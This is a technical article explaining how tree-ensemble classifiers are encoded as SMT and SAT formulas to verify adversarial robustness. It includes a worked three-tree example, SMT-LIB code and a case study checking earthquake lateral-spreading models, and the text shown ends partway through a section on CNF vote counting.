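# Verifying the robustness of tree ensembles with SMT and SAT solvers

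## Tree ensembles, robustness and what a solver decides

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that combines the outputs of many decision trees into one prediction. Random forests and gradient boosted trees are the two common kinds. Both work well on tabular data, where each example is a row of numbers such as an income and an account balance. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes their use as routine in many applications, especially in the financial sector.

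Tree ensembles, like neural networks, can change their answer when the input barely changes. Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models*, show a boosted model that mistakes an 80 km/h speed limit sign for a 30 km/h one after changes of at most 3 on a 256-step brightness scale. Tree ensembles may even be more brittle than other models. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, measured how much an image of a handwritten digit must change before a classifier gets it wrong. Tree ensembles were the most brittle models in the comparison, which included logistic regression and a small neural network, although their accuracy was competitive.

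Robustness verification means trying to prove that no such small change exists for a given input. One way is to write the ensemble and the possible change of class as a logical formula, then use a program called a solver to determine whether the formula has a solution.

### How the trees arrive at a class

A decision tree sends an input from its root down to a leaf. Each internal node applies a test, such as x1 ≤ 5, that compares one feature with a fixed threshold. The input goes to one child if the test holds and to the other otherwise. Each leaf holds a constant. Training sets the thresholds and constants, and a verifier takes them as given.

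Because each test checks a single feature, the inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, with one interval per feature. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, compute these boxes from the root down, starting with the whole input space. A test x1 ≤ 5 splits its node's box along x1, so the left child's x1 interval ends at 5 or below and the right child's begins at 5 or above. The intervals for all other features stay the same. Each interval is half-open, so (3, 5] includes 5 but not 3, because an input exactly at a threshold passes the test. This method does not work for "oblique" trees, whose nodes test several features together (such as x1 + x2 ≤ 7), because their leaf regions have slanted sides. Kantchelian and colleagues leave such trees out because ensembles rarely contain them, partly because building them takes a lot of computation.

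In a random forest, each tree learns from its own random sample of the training data, and usually from random subsets of the features. In the original design, each tree contributes one vote and the class with the most votes wins. In the Python library scikit-learn, each leaf instead holds a probability for every class, and the forest averages these over the trees. The two rules can give different results. If three trees give one of two classes the probabilities 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, that class loses the vote two to one but wins under averaging, with a mean of about 0.57. A proof about a forest that uses voting therefore may not hold for one that averages, even if the trees are the same.

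Boosting builds the trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, and adds up their leaf values. *XGBoost* (2016), the paper behind a widely used boosting system, defines the prediction as this sum. When there are two classes, the sign of the sum usually determines the class. With more classes, the model keeps a separate set of trees for each one and picks the class with the largest total. Boosting libraries often convert the totals into probabilities with an exponential function, which would be awkward to encode in a formula. The conversion keeps the order of the totals, so a verifier that checks only the class can leave it out. It can also skip the division in an average, which keeps the order too. A sum of leaf values therefore covers averaging forests, boosted trees, and two-class votes in which each leaf holds +1 or −1.

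### A three-tree example

The following ensemble has two features and three trees, so it is small enough to check by hand. The predicted class is the sign of the sum of the trees' outputs. Each tree outputs an odd number, and three odd numbers can't add up to zero, so there are no ties.

| | Rule | Value at (4, 6) | Value at (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A | +1 if x1 ≤ 5, otherwise −1 | +1 | +1 |
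| Tree B | −1 if x2 ≤ 4, otherwise +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Tree C | −1 if x1 ≤ 3; otherwise +1 if x2 ≤ 8, and −1 if x2 > 8 | +1 | −1 |
| Sum | | +3 | −1 |

Tree C has three leaf boxes. The first contains every input with x1 in (−∞, 3]. The other two cover the inputs with x1 in (3, ∞), split at x2 = 8.

Together, the trees use the thresholds 3 and 5 on x1 and 4 and 8 on x2. These four lines cut the plane into nine cells. Within a cell, every test has the same result, so each tree ends at the same leaf and the sum is constant. Naik and colleagues use this property to turn questions about a continuous input space into questions about a finite number of regions. There are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 ways to pick one leaf from each tree, but only eight can occur, because the leaves' boxes in each of the other four combinations have no point in common.

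The number of leaf combinations is finite but can be very large. A hundred trees with 64 leaves each have up to 64^100 combinations, and even if most of them are impossible, no program can check them one by one.

### Robustness at one input

The perturbation region around an input x is the set of all inputs that differ from x by at most ε on every feature. Distance is measured in the L∞ norm, which is the largest change on any single feature, so the region is a square when there are two features and a box when there are more. The ensemble is locally robust at x for a given ε if it predicts the same class everywhere in the region. The minimal adversarial perturbation, r*, is the smallest distance from x at which the predicted class can change.

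For the example input (4, 6), r* is 2. The class stays the same when each feature changes by at most 1.5, but it can change when features move by up to 2. For instance, it changes at (3, 4), where x1 has moved by 1 and x2 by 2.

Chen and colleagues include inputs at distance exactly ε in the region, while Einziger and colleagues exclude them. For ε = 2, the example input is therefore robust under the second definition but not under the first. There may also be no smallest distance at which the class changes. Moving x1 from 4 to 5 does not change tree A, because 5 still passes the test, but any move beyond 5 does. If the class changes at every distance above some value but not at the value itself, r* is a limit that no class-changing input attains.

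L∞ is one of several norms that can measure the change to an input. Kantchelian and colleagues also consider the number of changed features (L0), the sum of the absolute changes (L1) and straight-line distance (L2). L∞ lets every feature change at once by up to the same small amount, which is a fair model of noise in an image. It works less well for features with different scales, such as age and annual income, unless they are first rescaled.

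The definition of robustness is "local", covering one input at a time, because no classifier that predicts more than one class can be robust at all inputs. As Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani point out in *Formal Verification of Random Forests in Safety-Critical Applications*, there is always a boundary between two classes, and the classifier is not robust at points right next to it on either side.

### Why samples and gradients do not settle the matter

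One way to check robustness is to run the ensemble on many inputs sampled from the perturbation region. Finding an input with a different class proves that the ensemble is not robust there, but finding none shows very little, because the region contains infinitely many points and the test covers only a few.

Random sampling can miss every input that changes the class, as the example shows. For ε = 2, the region is the square with x1 from 2 to 6 and x2 from 4 to 8. It contains inputs with the other class, but they all lie on its bottom edge, where x2 is exactly 4. A random point of the square falls on that edge with probability zero, so no amount of uniform sampling can be expected to find one. For ε = 2.1, the inputs that flip the class fill a little under 2% of the larger square, and a hundred random samples still miss all of them about 15% of the time. Taking more samples soon fixes this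 when there are two features, but with several hundred, these inputs can fill so little of the region that sampling has practically no chance of finding one.

An adversarial attack is a more directed search. Attacks on neural networks usually follow the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input feature changes. The attacker computes the gradient, takes a step in the direction that worsens the prediction most, and repeats. This doesn't work on tree ensembles because their output is a step function, constant inside each cell with jumps at the borders. At both (4, 6) and (4.3, 5.9), the sum is 3 and the gradient is zero, so the attacker can't use the gradient to tell that (3, 4) is worth trying. On the borders, where the output does change, the gradient does not exist.

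Trees can still be attacked. Chen and colleagues list methods that need only the predicted class at inputs the attacker chooses, and Kantchelian and colleagues built a fast approximate attack that computes how the ensemble's output differs between neighbouring inputs. But a successful attack gives only an upper bound on r*, which can be no larger than the change the attack found. If an attack fails, the model may be robust or the attack may have been weak.

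Verification instead computes either r* itself or a lower bound on it, a distance within which the class certainly stays the same. A verifier is sound if it never calls an input robust when it is not, and complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the input is robust. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, treat soundness as a requirement for every formal method, but warn that a tool may be sound only for exact real-number arithmetic and not for the rounded arithmetic that computers use. Many tools give up completeness for speed.

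A fast verifier illustrates the difference. For each tree separately, it finds the lowest value among the leaves that the perturbation region touches, then adds up these values. If the total is positive, no input in the region can have a negative sum, so the method is sound. In the example with ε = 1, tree C can drop to −1 while A and B stay at +1, so the total is +1 and the method proves the input robust. With ε = 1.5, both A and C can drop to −1, so the total is −1 and the method ends without a proof, even though the input is robust. The proof fails because A and C never take their low values at the same point, which a calculation that treats the trees one at a time cannot establish. The method proves a lower bound of 1, while r* is 2. To close the gap, a verifier has to consider all trees at the same input.

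### What SAT and SMT solvers decide

SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether a formula over true/false variables can be made true. Write ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", and take these two lines, both of which have to hold:

```
p ∨ q
¬p
```

Setting p to false and q to true satisfies both, so the formula is satisfiable. Adding ¬q as a third line would make it unsatisfiable, because no choice of values would satisfy all three.

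The two lines are also in conjunctive normal form, or CNF, which is an "and" of clauses, where each clause is an "or" of variables or their negations. SAT solvers generally expect this form. Not every formula has it from the start, but every formula can be rewritten. Of the next two lines, which are true in exactly the same cases, the first is not in CNF and the second is:

```
(p ∧ q) ∨ r
(p ∨ r) ∧ (q ∨ r)
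```

SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories. An SMT solver handles the same kind of logic, but the formula may also contain statements from some other theory, here arithmetic. An example comes from de Moura and Bjørner, in their introduction *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*:

```
a ≥ 3 ∨ a ≥ 5
¬(a ≥ 3)
```

It has the same shape as the SAT example, with a ≥ 3 for p and a ≥ 5 for q. As pure logic it is satisfiable, with the first statement false and the second true, but arithmetic rules this out because a number below 3 cannot be 5 or more. An SMT solver combines both kinds of reasoning and returns "unsat". Threshold tests in trees depend on each other in the same way. In the three-tree ensemble, an input that passes x1 ≤ 3 in tree C must also pass x1 ≤ 5 in tree A.

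It remains to put the question the right way round. Robustness is a statement about every input in the region, whereas a solver looks for one assignment of values that makes a formula true. Asking it for an input in the region that keeps its class would be useless, because it could return the original input. The standard move, which Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, explain in a tutorial for beginners, is to assert the assumptions together with the negation of what one hopes to prove. If that combination has no solution, the hoped-for statement follows from the assumptions. For robustness, the negation is that some input in the region has a different class. In the example, with x1 and x2 now standing for the changed input:

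```
4 − ε ≤ x1 ≤ 4 + ε  and  6 − ε ≤ x2 ≤ 6 + ε
A(x1, x2) + B(x1, x2) + C(x1, x2) < 0
```

For ε = 1.5 these constraints are unsatisfiable, so there is no counterexample and the input is robust. For ε = 2 they are satisfiable, and the solver returns values that satisfy them, such as x1 = 3 and x2 = 4. Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the trees, but an "unsat" result covers infinitely many inputs, so trusting it means trusting both the solver and the formula. The solver can also run out of time before reaching either result. Einziger and colleagues stopped each check after ten minutes.

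A solver that answers this yes/no question can also find r*. Chen and colleagues propose a binary search that raises ε if the input is robust and lowers it otherwise. For trees, the search can end with the exact value, since the class can change only when the region reaches a new threshold. Across both features, the thresholds in the example lie at distances 1 and 2 from (4, 6), so r* must be 1 or 2. The "unsat" result at ε = 1.5 rules out 1, and the flip at (3, 4) confirms 2.

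### Where the methods come from

Exact methods for tree ensembles existed before SMT solvers were applied to them. In a 2016 conference paper, Kantchelian and colleagues found the nearest input with a different class by mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which optimizes a linear function when some variables must be whole numbers. In 2018 Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani presented VoRF, a tool that enumerates the boxes on which a random forest has constant output and checks them one by one. At about the same time, Einziger and colleagues used SMT solvers to verify boosted trees with their tool VeriGB. Sato and colleagues also used SMT solvers, in work that, according to Urban and Miné, covers random forests too. In 2019 Chen and colleagues recast the same yes/no question, without an SMT solver, as a search for cliques, sets of nodes that are all connected to one another, in a graph whose nodes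 are leaves. In *VARF* (2020), Nie and colleagues returned to SMT for random forests and explained each proof through minimal unsatisfiable cores, sets of contradictory constraints that become satisfiable if any one is removed. *MUC-driven Feature Importance Measurement and Adversarial Analysis for Random Forest* (2022) used these cores to find which features matter most for a single prediction.

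## Writing the ensemble and the question as an SMT formula

The query for the three-tree example contains the expressions A(x1, x2), B(x1, x2) and C(x1, x2). Each stands for a decision tree, which is a procedure and must be translated into statements about numbers before an SMT solver can use it. For their tool VeriGB, Einziger and colleagues translate boosted trees this way, starting with a single leaf and working up to the whole classifier. Their formulas use only linear real arithmetic, the theory of sums, comparisons and multiplication by constants. VeriGB passes them to Z3, an SMT solver from Microsoft Research.

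### From one leaf to the classifier

The variables x1, x2 and so on stand for the features of the changed input, and the solver looks for values of them that make the formula true. Take a leaf with value v, and let t1 to td be the conditions on the path from the root to that leaf. Where the path follows the "yes" branch of a node, the condition is the node's test. Where it follows the "no" branch, the condition is the negation of the test. The formula for the leaf is:

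```
leaf(l):   t1 ∧ t2 ∧ … ∧ td ∧ (w = v)
```

The conditions describe the leaf box, and the new variable w holds the output of the tree. In tree C of the example, the leaf for x1 above 3 and x2 up to 8 becomes:

```
(x1 > 3) ∧ (x2 ≤ 8) ∧ (wC = 1)
```

The formula for a tree is an "or" of the formulas for its leaves:

```
tree(D):   leaf(l1) ∨ leaf(l2) ∨ … ∨ leaf(lm)
```

No input can reach two leaves, so at most one part of the "or" is true for any input, even though an "or" generally allows several. This is because the paths to any two leaves separate at some node, where one path requires the node's test and the other requires its negation. Every input also reaches some leaf, because it either passes or fails each test it meets. So for any values of x1, x2 and so on, the formula is true if w equals the tree's output and false otherwise.

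Every input satisfies the formula when paired with the tree's real output, so an "unsat" result covers every possible input. Each solution also pairs an input with the tree's real output, so any counterexample the solver finds is a counterexample for the model.

An ensemble that adds up its trees needs all the tree formulas at once, plus a sum:

```
total(R):   tree(D1) ∧ tree(D2) ∧ … ∧ tree(Dr) ∧ (s = w1 + w2 + … + wr)
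```

Each tree has its own output variable, but all the trees share the input variables x1, x2 and so on. Any solution therefore describes a single input and the leaves it reaches, which the fast tree-by-tree bound could not guarantee.

The formula is fairly short. A hundred trees with 64 leaves each give only 6,400 leaf formulas, but the solver has to handle the 64^100 combinations of one leaf per tree.

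With two classes, the sign of s usually gives the class and nothing more is needed. With c classes, the sets of trees R1 to Rc have their own totals, s1 to sc, and the formula has to pick out the class with the largest, an operation that mathematicians call argmax:

```
classifier:   total(R1) ∧ total(R2) ∧ … ∧ total(Rc)
              ∧ for every class j:   (class = j) ↔ (sj > sk for every k ≠ j)
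```

The symbol ↔ means "if and only if". The last line is short for c statements, one per class, all of which must hold. If only one had to hold, with three or more classes the solver could satisfy the statement for a losing class and give the variable "class" a wrong value.

Ties need a separate rule. If two classes share the largest total, no total is larger than all the others, so "class" can't equal any of the class numbers. Depending on which values the encoding allows for "class", the solver will either return a change of class that the model never makes or skip the tied inputs. Einziger and colleagues assume that every input has exactly one class and suggest using the class numbers to break ties. If the lower number wins, the comparison for class j becomes sj > sk for every k below j, and sj ≥ sk for every k above j.

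### Adding the region and the change of class

Let o1, o2 and so on be the feature values of the original input, and let a be its predicted class. These are constants in the formula, since running the model once gives a. The robustness question then adds two parts:

```
region:   oi − ε ≤ xi ≤ oi + ε   for every feature i
change:   class ≠ a
```

The first line expresses |xi − oi| ≤ ε as a pair of linear inequalities, and the second is the negated robustness property. A solution that satisfies both lines and the classifier formula is a counterexample. If none exists, the input is robust for this ε.

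### Making the query smaller

Einziger and colleagues shorten this query in two ways before solving starts. One is to drop leaves whose paths have conditions that contradict the region. The formula for such a leaf is false in every solution, so deleting it from the "or" does not change the set of solutions.

For the L∞ norm, the encoder can find these leaves without a solver. Each test involves one feature, so the encoder can walk down the tree and compare each threshold with the interval from oi − ε to oi + ε. If the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold, the encoder drops the branch on the other side. A tree with only one leaf left becomes a constant. This removes the most leaves when ε is small, because few thresholds then fall inside the intervals.

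Unreachable branches can also be removed for questions other than robustness. *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) gives the example of a question about men aged 32 or older. If a node tests whether age is below 23, none of these men can reach its "yes" branch, so that branch can be removed.

The other way is to ask about each rival class separately. Leaving ties aside, the step rests on this equivalence:

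```
some x in the region has class ≠ a
        ⇔
for some class q ≠ a, some x in the region has sq > sa
```

The predicted class changes from a exactly when some other class q has a larger total than a. VeriGB therefore runs c − 1 queries in parallel, one for each q. The input is robust if all of them are unsatisfiable, and the first counterexample stops the rest. The German traffic signs in the experiments have 43 classes, so they require 42 queries.

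Each of these is much simpler than the original. It has no argmax, and it needs only the trees of classes a and q, because the totals of the other classes no longer appear. For the traffic signs, a query needs the trees of only 2 of the 43 classes.

A counterexample to the query for q proves only that the predicted class is no longer a. The model may not assign the input to q, since a third class may have a larger total than both. The tie rule also applies here, so if the lower class number wins ties, the comparison must be sq ≥ sa whenever q is below a.

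### The example at ε = 1.5 and ε = 2

For the input (4, 6), the full query before any shortening is:

```
tree A:   (x1 ≤ 5 ∧ wA = 1) ∨ (x1 > 5 ∧ wA = −1)
tree B:   (x2 ≤ 4 ∧ wB = −1) ∨ (x2 > 4 ∧ wB = 1)
tree C:   (x1 ≤ 3 ∧ wC = −1) ∨ (x1 > 3 ∧ x2 ≤ 8 ∧ wC = 1)
                             ∨ (x1 > 3 ∧ x2 > 8 ∧ wC = −1)
total:    s = wA + wB + wC
region:   4 − ε ≤ x1 ≤ 4 + ε  ∧  6 − ε ≤ x2 ≤ 6 + ε
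change:   s < 0
```

At ε = 1.5, x1 runs from 2.5 to 5.5 and x2 from 4.5 to 7.5. Since x2 can't get down to 4, B's −1 leaf drops out. It can't go above 8 either, so C loses its leaf for x2 > 8. The remaining tests on x2 are true everywhere in the region, which leaves:

```
(x1 ≤ 5 ∧ wA = 1) ∨ (x1 > 5 ∧ wA = −1)
wB = 1
(x1 ≤ 3 ∧ wC = −1) ∨ (x1 > 3 ∧ wC = 1)
2.5 ≤ x1 ≤ 5.5
wA + wB + wC < 0
```

Because wB is 1, the sum is negative only if wA and wC are both −1. But wA = −1 requires x1 > 5 and wC = −1 requires x1 ≤ 3, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the input is robust. Finding this contradiction requires arithmetic, because propositional logic alone would allow "x1 ≤ 5" to be false while "x1 ≤ 3" is true.

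At ε = 2, x1 ranges from 2 to 6 and x2 from 4 to 8. C's leaf for x2 > 8 is still unreachable, but B's −1 leaf is reachable again because x2 = 4 is now allowed. The formula has two groups of solutions, both with x2 = 4. B and C output −1 when x1 ≤ 3, and A and B output −1 when x1 > 5. The solver might return a point from either group, such as (3, 4) or (5.5, 4).

In all of these solutions, x2 is exactly 4, so the formula would be unsatisfiable if tree B tested x2 < 4 instead of x2 ≤ 4. An encoder therefore has to copy the model's exact comparisons.

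### Writing a tree as a nested if-then-else

The "or" of leaves is only one way to write a tree. Sato, Kuruma and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model …*, turn each path into an implication and require all of them. For tree C:

```
(x1 ≤ 3 → wC = −1)
(x1 > 3 ∧ x2 ≤ 8 → wC = 1)
(x1 > 3 ∧ x2 > 8 → wC = −1)
```

For any input, exactly one left-hand side holds, and that line fixes the output. The other two lines are true whatever wC is. So this version has the same solutions as the "or" of leaves.

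The two versions behave differently if a bug in the encoder drops a leaf that the region can reach. In the "or" version, no solution can include an input from that leaf's box, so the solver may miss a real counterexample and the verifier may report a fragile input as robust. In the implication version, the tree's output at those inputs is unconstrained, so the solver may return a false counterexample. This failure is safer because running the model on the counterexample will expose it.

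Writing out every path also repeats many tests. A balanced tree with 64 leaves has 63 internal nodes and six tests on each path, so its leaf formulas contain 6 × 64 = 384 tests. Devos and colleagues avoid most of this repetition by encoding each internal node as "either the test and the left child's formula both hold, or the test fails and the right child's formula holds". Each node's test then appears twice, for a total of 126.

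Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, gets by with 63, using the if-then-else operation that SMT solvers provide:

```
encode(leaf)  =  the leaf's value
encode(node)  =  If(test, encode(left child), encode(right child))
```

Tree C becomes If(x1 ≤ 3, −1, If(x2 ≤ 8, 1, −1)). This expression is a number, so the trees can go straight into the sum without the variables wA, wB and wC. The complete query for ε = 1.5 then fits into a few lines of SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, in which "ite" stands for if-then-else and operators come before their arguments:

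```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(declare-const x1 Real)
(declare-const x2 Real)
(assert (and (<= 2.5 x1) (<= x1 5.5)))
(assert (and (<= 4.5 x2) (<= x2 7.5)))
(assert (< (+ (ite (<= x1 5.0) 1.0 (- 1.0))
              (ite (<= x2 4.0) (- 1.0) 1.0)
              (ite (<= x1 3.0) (- 1.0)
                   (ite (<= x2 8.0) 1.0 (- 1.0))))
           0.0))
(check-sat)
```

The first line names the theory, quantifier-free linear real arithmetic. "Quantifier-free" means that the formula contains no "for all" or "there exists". The negated property needs neither, because the solver already checks whether satisfying values exist. Kumar notes that the decision procedure for this theory always terminates, though not necessarily quickly.

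### Checking models of earthquake damage

Kumar used the if-then-else encoding and Z3 to check models that predict lateral spreading. Lateral spreading is the permanent sideways movement of ground towards a "free face", such as a riverbank, when an earthquake liquefies the soil. The training data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. Each site has four features: groundwater depth, distance to the nearest free face, ground slope and peak ground acceleration as a multiple of gravity (g).

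The queries have the same form as a robustness query, but with a much bigger box and a different property. Instead of a small region around one site, the box covers nearly the full range of the data. Instead of an unchanged class, the property is one of four rules that Kumar expects any sensible model to follow:

- Deep water: if the groundwater is more than 5 m down, the model does not predict spreading.
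- Shaking: stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk.
- Distance: more than 2.5 km from a free face and with shaking below 0.35 g, the model does not predict spreading.
- Flat ground: the distance rule, but only where the slope is also below 0.1%.

Kumar checked an XGBoost ensemble of 100 trees, with a maximum depth of 5 and 2,380 leaves in all, and an explainable boosting machine (EBM). An EBM adds up step functions of one or two features each, so it also translates into nested if-then-elses. Some versions were trained with monotone constraints, which force the prediction to move in only one direction as a feature increases.

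| Model | Test accuracy | Deep water | Shaking | Distance | Flat ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | 82.5% | violated | violated | violated | violated |
| XGBoost, monotone in three features | 69.3% | violated | proved | violated | violated |
| EBM, unconstrained | 80.1% | violated | violated | violated | violated |
| EBM, monotone in shaking | 70.5% | violated | proved | violated | violated |
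| EBM, monotone in all four features | 67.2% | violated | proved | proved | proved |

Monotone constraints made the models obey the shaking rule, as they should, but lowered accuracy by about 10 to 13 percentage points. They do not guarantee the deep-water rule. A constraint can force the risk to fall as the groundwater gets deeper, but the risk may still be above one half at 5 m if the other features raise it. Even the most constrained model narrowly broke this rule, with a counterexample that has groundwater at 5.003 m and a predicted probability of 50.3%.

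Most of the queries were fast. For the unconstrained XGBoost model, Z3 found a counterexample to each rule within a second, and to the distance rule in 0.19 seconds. Kumar also searched for a violation of the distance rule by running the same model on a grid of 1.6 billion points, which took 184 seconds and found nothing. Even with only four features, sampling missed the violations because they lie where the distance is between 2.500 and 2.505 km and the slope is below 0.05%, and the grid points were too far apart to hit that region.

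The EBM was slower because its formula is much larger. The two-feature terms alone take about 23,400 if-then-else nodes, and one query about the distance rule ran for 1,331 seconds.

The shaking rule is harder to check because it compares two inputs. The direct query contains two copies of the ensemble, whose inputs differ only in shaking, and requires the copy with stronger shaking to have a lower total. For the constrained XGBoost model, Z3 took 480 seconds to prove that this is impossible. Checking the 100 trees separately took 0.6 seconds altogether. The separate checks are enough to prove the rule because a sum of functions that never decrease also never decreases. They can't refute it, since the other trees may offset a decrease in one tree.

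The practical importance of the violations is less clear. Kumar chose the 2.5 km and 0.35 g limits to suit Christchurch, and only four training sites fall under the distance rule. None of the four had spreading, and the model's prediction at the counterexample was a marginal 54%. The results do show that a model with over 80% accuracy can break a simple rule where training data is sparse. The short running times are for models with four features, and Kumar expects models with many more to need simplifying before verification.

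Two details of the translation could have made the results wrong. XGBoost adds a constant, the base score, to the sum of the trees, but stores it separately. Leaving it out would shift every total by that constant. XGBoost also computes with 32-bit numbers while Z3 uses exact ones, so Kumar rounded the thresholds and inputs to 32 bits before encoding them. When Kumar ran the counterexamples through the XGBoost model, they all gave the same totals as in the formula.

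### Other kinds of features and distances

Features on different scales do not have to share one ε. *MUC-driven Feature Importance Measurement and Adversarial Analysis for Random Forest* gives each feature its own bound τi, so the region becomes |xi − oi| ≤ τi. Setting a bound to zero keeps that feature fixed. The region is still a box, so the formula is no harder to write.

Some features, such as pixel brightness, can only be whole numbers. Einziger and colleagues restrict these to the whole numbers within ε of the original value. Treating them as real numbers would still be sound, because a formula with no solution in the real numbers has none in the whole numbers either, but it could produce false alarms. If two trees compare a pixel's brightness with 3.2 and 3.7, the solver might return a counterexample with brightness 3.5, which no image contains.

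Categories cause a similar problem. A common way to feed a category with three options into a model is one-hot encoding, which uses three 0/1 features of which exactly one is 1. The solver has no way of knowing this unless the formula includes it:

```
e1 + e2 + e3 = 1,   where e1, e2 and e3 are each 0 or 1
```

Without this line, the solver can take the "yes" branch for two options at once, as if a person had two highest education levels. Devos and colleagues warn that such combinations can lead to extremely large outputs that no real example would produce.

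One-hot features also fit awkwardly with the L∞ norm, because the category can't change if ε is below 1 and can change to any other if ε is 1 or more. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, deal with this by measuring the change in each feature on a scale from 0 to 1, dividing numerical differences by the feature's range and counting any change of category as 1. They want to tell people what would have to be different for a model to change its decision about them, for example on a loan. Finding the nearest such change is the same problem as finding r*, and they solve it with Z3 and a binary search on the distance.

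For a random forest trained on the Adult census data, Karimi and colleagues looked for the nearest input with a different class for each of 500 people. Under the L∞ norm, this input had a different age for 84.4% of them. Requiring age to stay the same increased the distance for these people by 32.8% on average. An r* for tabular data therefore depends on which features the formula allows to change, and means little without a list of them.

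The L1 norm, which adds up the changes to all features, also fits into linear arithmetic. It takes one extra variable di per feature:

```
di ≥ xi − oi   and   di ≥ oi − xi   for every feature i
d1 + d2 + … + dm ≤ ε
```

Each di is at least |xi − oi|, so the di can add up to ε or less exactly when the absolute changes do. Straight-line distance (L2) cannot be encoded this way because it needs squares.

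Under L1, the shortest way into a leaf's box is to move each feature just far enough to enter its interval. If these moves add up to more than ε, we can drop the leaf. In the example with an L1 distance of 2, this removes only C's leaf for x2 > 8. Each of the other −1 leaves can be reached on its own, but flipping the prediction takes two at once. The nearest input that reaches two is (3, 4), at a distance of 1 + 2 = 3. So the input is robust at 2, but the solver still has to prove it.

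### Regression and random forests

For a regression model, which predicts a number such as a price, there is no class to change. Einziger and colleagues call such a model (ε, δ)-robust at an input if no change within ε moves the output by more than δ. If p is the prediction for the original input, the negated property is:

```
(s > p + δ) ∨ (s < p − δ)
```

One test of this method used house sales in King County, Washington. The six features that measure area could each change by up to 160 square feet, and the question was whether the predicted price could move by more than $100,000.

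For random forests, the main change is in the leaves. If the forest averages probabilities, each leaf has one value for every class, so *MUC-driven Feature Importance Measurement and Adversarial Analysis for Random Forest* adapts VeriGB's formulas to compare the mean probabilities. A leaf of a three-class forest might look like this:

```
(x1 ≤ 5) ∧ (w1 = 0.7) ∧ (w2 = 0.2) ∧ (w3 = 0.1)
```

Adding up w1 over all the trees gives the total for class 1, and the other classes' totals are computed the same way. The rest of the formula is the same as for boosted trees. This also works for a forest that votes, because each leaf can hold a 1 for the class it votes for and a 0 for the others.

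The two kinds of forest often behave alike in practice. If training continues until each leaf contains examples of only one class, every leaf probability is 1 or 0, and averaging them gives the same result as counting votes.

Voting makes ties far more common. A hundred trees can easily split 50 to 50, whereas the totals of two boosted classes will rarely be exactly equal. The formula therefore has to follow the software's rule for breaking ties. According to *Ensembles*, a page of scikit-learn's user guide, the library's general-purpose voting classifier picks the tied class that comes first in sorted order. With two classes and 100 trees, the first class therefore needs 50 votes to win and the second needs 51. Such rules only count trees, so a formula over true/false variables can express them without arithmetic.

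## Writing a voting forest in CNF for a SAT solver

A SAT solver works only with true/false variables, so its formula cannot contain the value of x1 or a sum of leaf values. A voting forest can still be encoded, because its prediction depends only on which tests the input passes and how many trees vote for each class, and logic alone can express both. *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence* (Gisolfi, 2022) uses this idea in the verifier TEA (Tree Ensemble Accreditor), which encodes a voting forest and a robustness question as CNF and passes the clauses to CaDiCaL, an open-source SAT solver.

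The three-tree ensemble counts as a voting forest with two classes. All three trees output +1 at (4, 6), so another input gets a different class if at least two of the trees output −1 there.

### Only the order of the thresholds matters

TEA gives every internal node a threshold variable, which is true if the input passes the node's test. The example has four:

```
t3:  x1 ≤ 3        u4:  x2 ≤ 4
t5:  x1 ≤ 5        u8:  x2 ≤ 8
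```

To a SAT solver these are four unrelated names, so it could make t3 true and t5 false. An SMT solver rules this out by arithmetic. TEA instead sorts the thresholds of each feature and adds an order constraint from each one to the next:

```
t3 → t5     as a clause:   ¬t3 ∨ t5
u4 → u8     as a clause:   ¬u4 ∨ u8
```

Only neighbouring thresholds on the same feature need an order constraint. If a third node tests x1 ≤ 9, the constraints linking 3 to 5 and 5 to 9 already imply the one linking 3 to 9. The number of order constraints therefore grows only linearly with the number of internal nodes. If two nodes test the same threshold, two clauses make their variables equal.

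The order constraints are the only facts about numbers that the formula needs. In any assignment that obeys them, each feature's variables are false up to some threshold and true from there on, so they describe an interval between neighbouring thresholds. Picking any number from each feature's interval gives an input with exactly the test results in the assignment. In the example, each such assignment to the threshold variables stands for one of the nine cells of the threshold grid.

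For whole-number features, the encoding must also make the variables for thresholds such as 3.2 and 3.7 equal, because no whole number lies between them.

One-hot categories fit into clauses as well. The condition that exactly one of e1, e2 and e3 is 1 becomes:

```
e1 ∨ e2 ∨ e3        ¬e1 ∨ ¬e2        ¬e1 ∨ ¬e3        ¬e2 ∨ ¬e3
```

Splitting a categorical feature into 0/1 features adds variables and clauses for every value. Gisolfi found the formulas still manageable with 40 values, but expects a feature like postcode to require too much computation.

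### From tests to votes

TEA also has a variable for every node, which is true if the input reaches that node. The root's variable is always true. For an internal node n with threshold variable T, the rules for its two children are:

```
left child   ↔  n ∧ T
right child  ↔  n ∧ ¬T
```

Each rule turns into three clauses. For the left child L they are:

```
¬L ∨ n
¬L ∨ T
L ∨ ¬n ∨ ¬T
```

Applied from the root, these rules make exactly one leaf of each tree true. Each tree also has one vote variable per class. A true leaf implies the vote for its class, and a vote implies that one of the tree's leaves with that class is true.

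With two classes, one vote variable per tree is enough. Let a, b and c be true if trees A, B and C output −1. The trees in the example are so small that the node variables can drop out, which leaves:

```
a ↔ ¬t5
b ↔ u4
c ↔ t3 ∨ ¬u8
```

### Counting without arithmetic

For three trees, three clauses express "at least two of a, b and c":

```
a ∨ b        a ∨ c        b ∨ c
```

This approach does not scale. To require at least 51 votes from 100 trees, it needs a clause for every group of 50 trees, or about 10^29 clauses.

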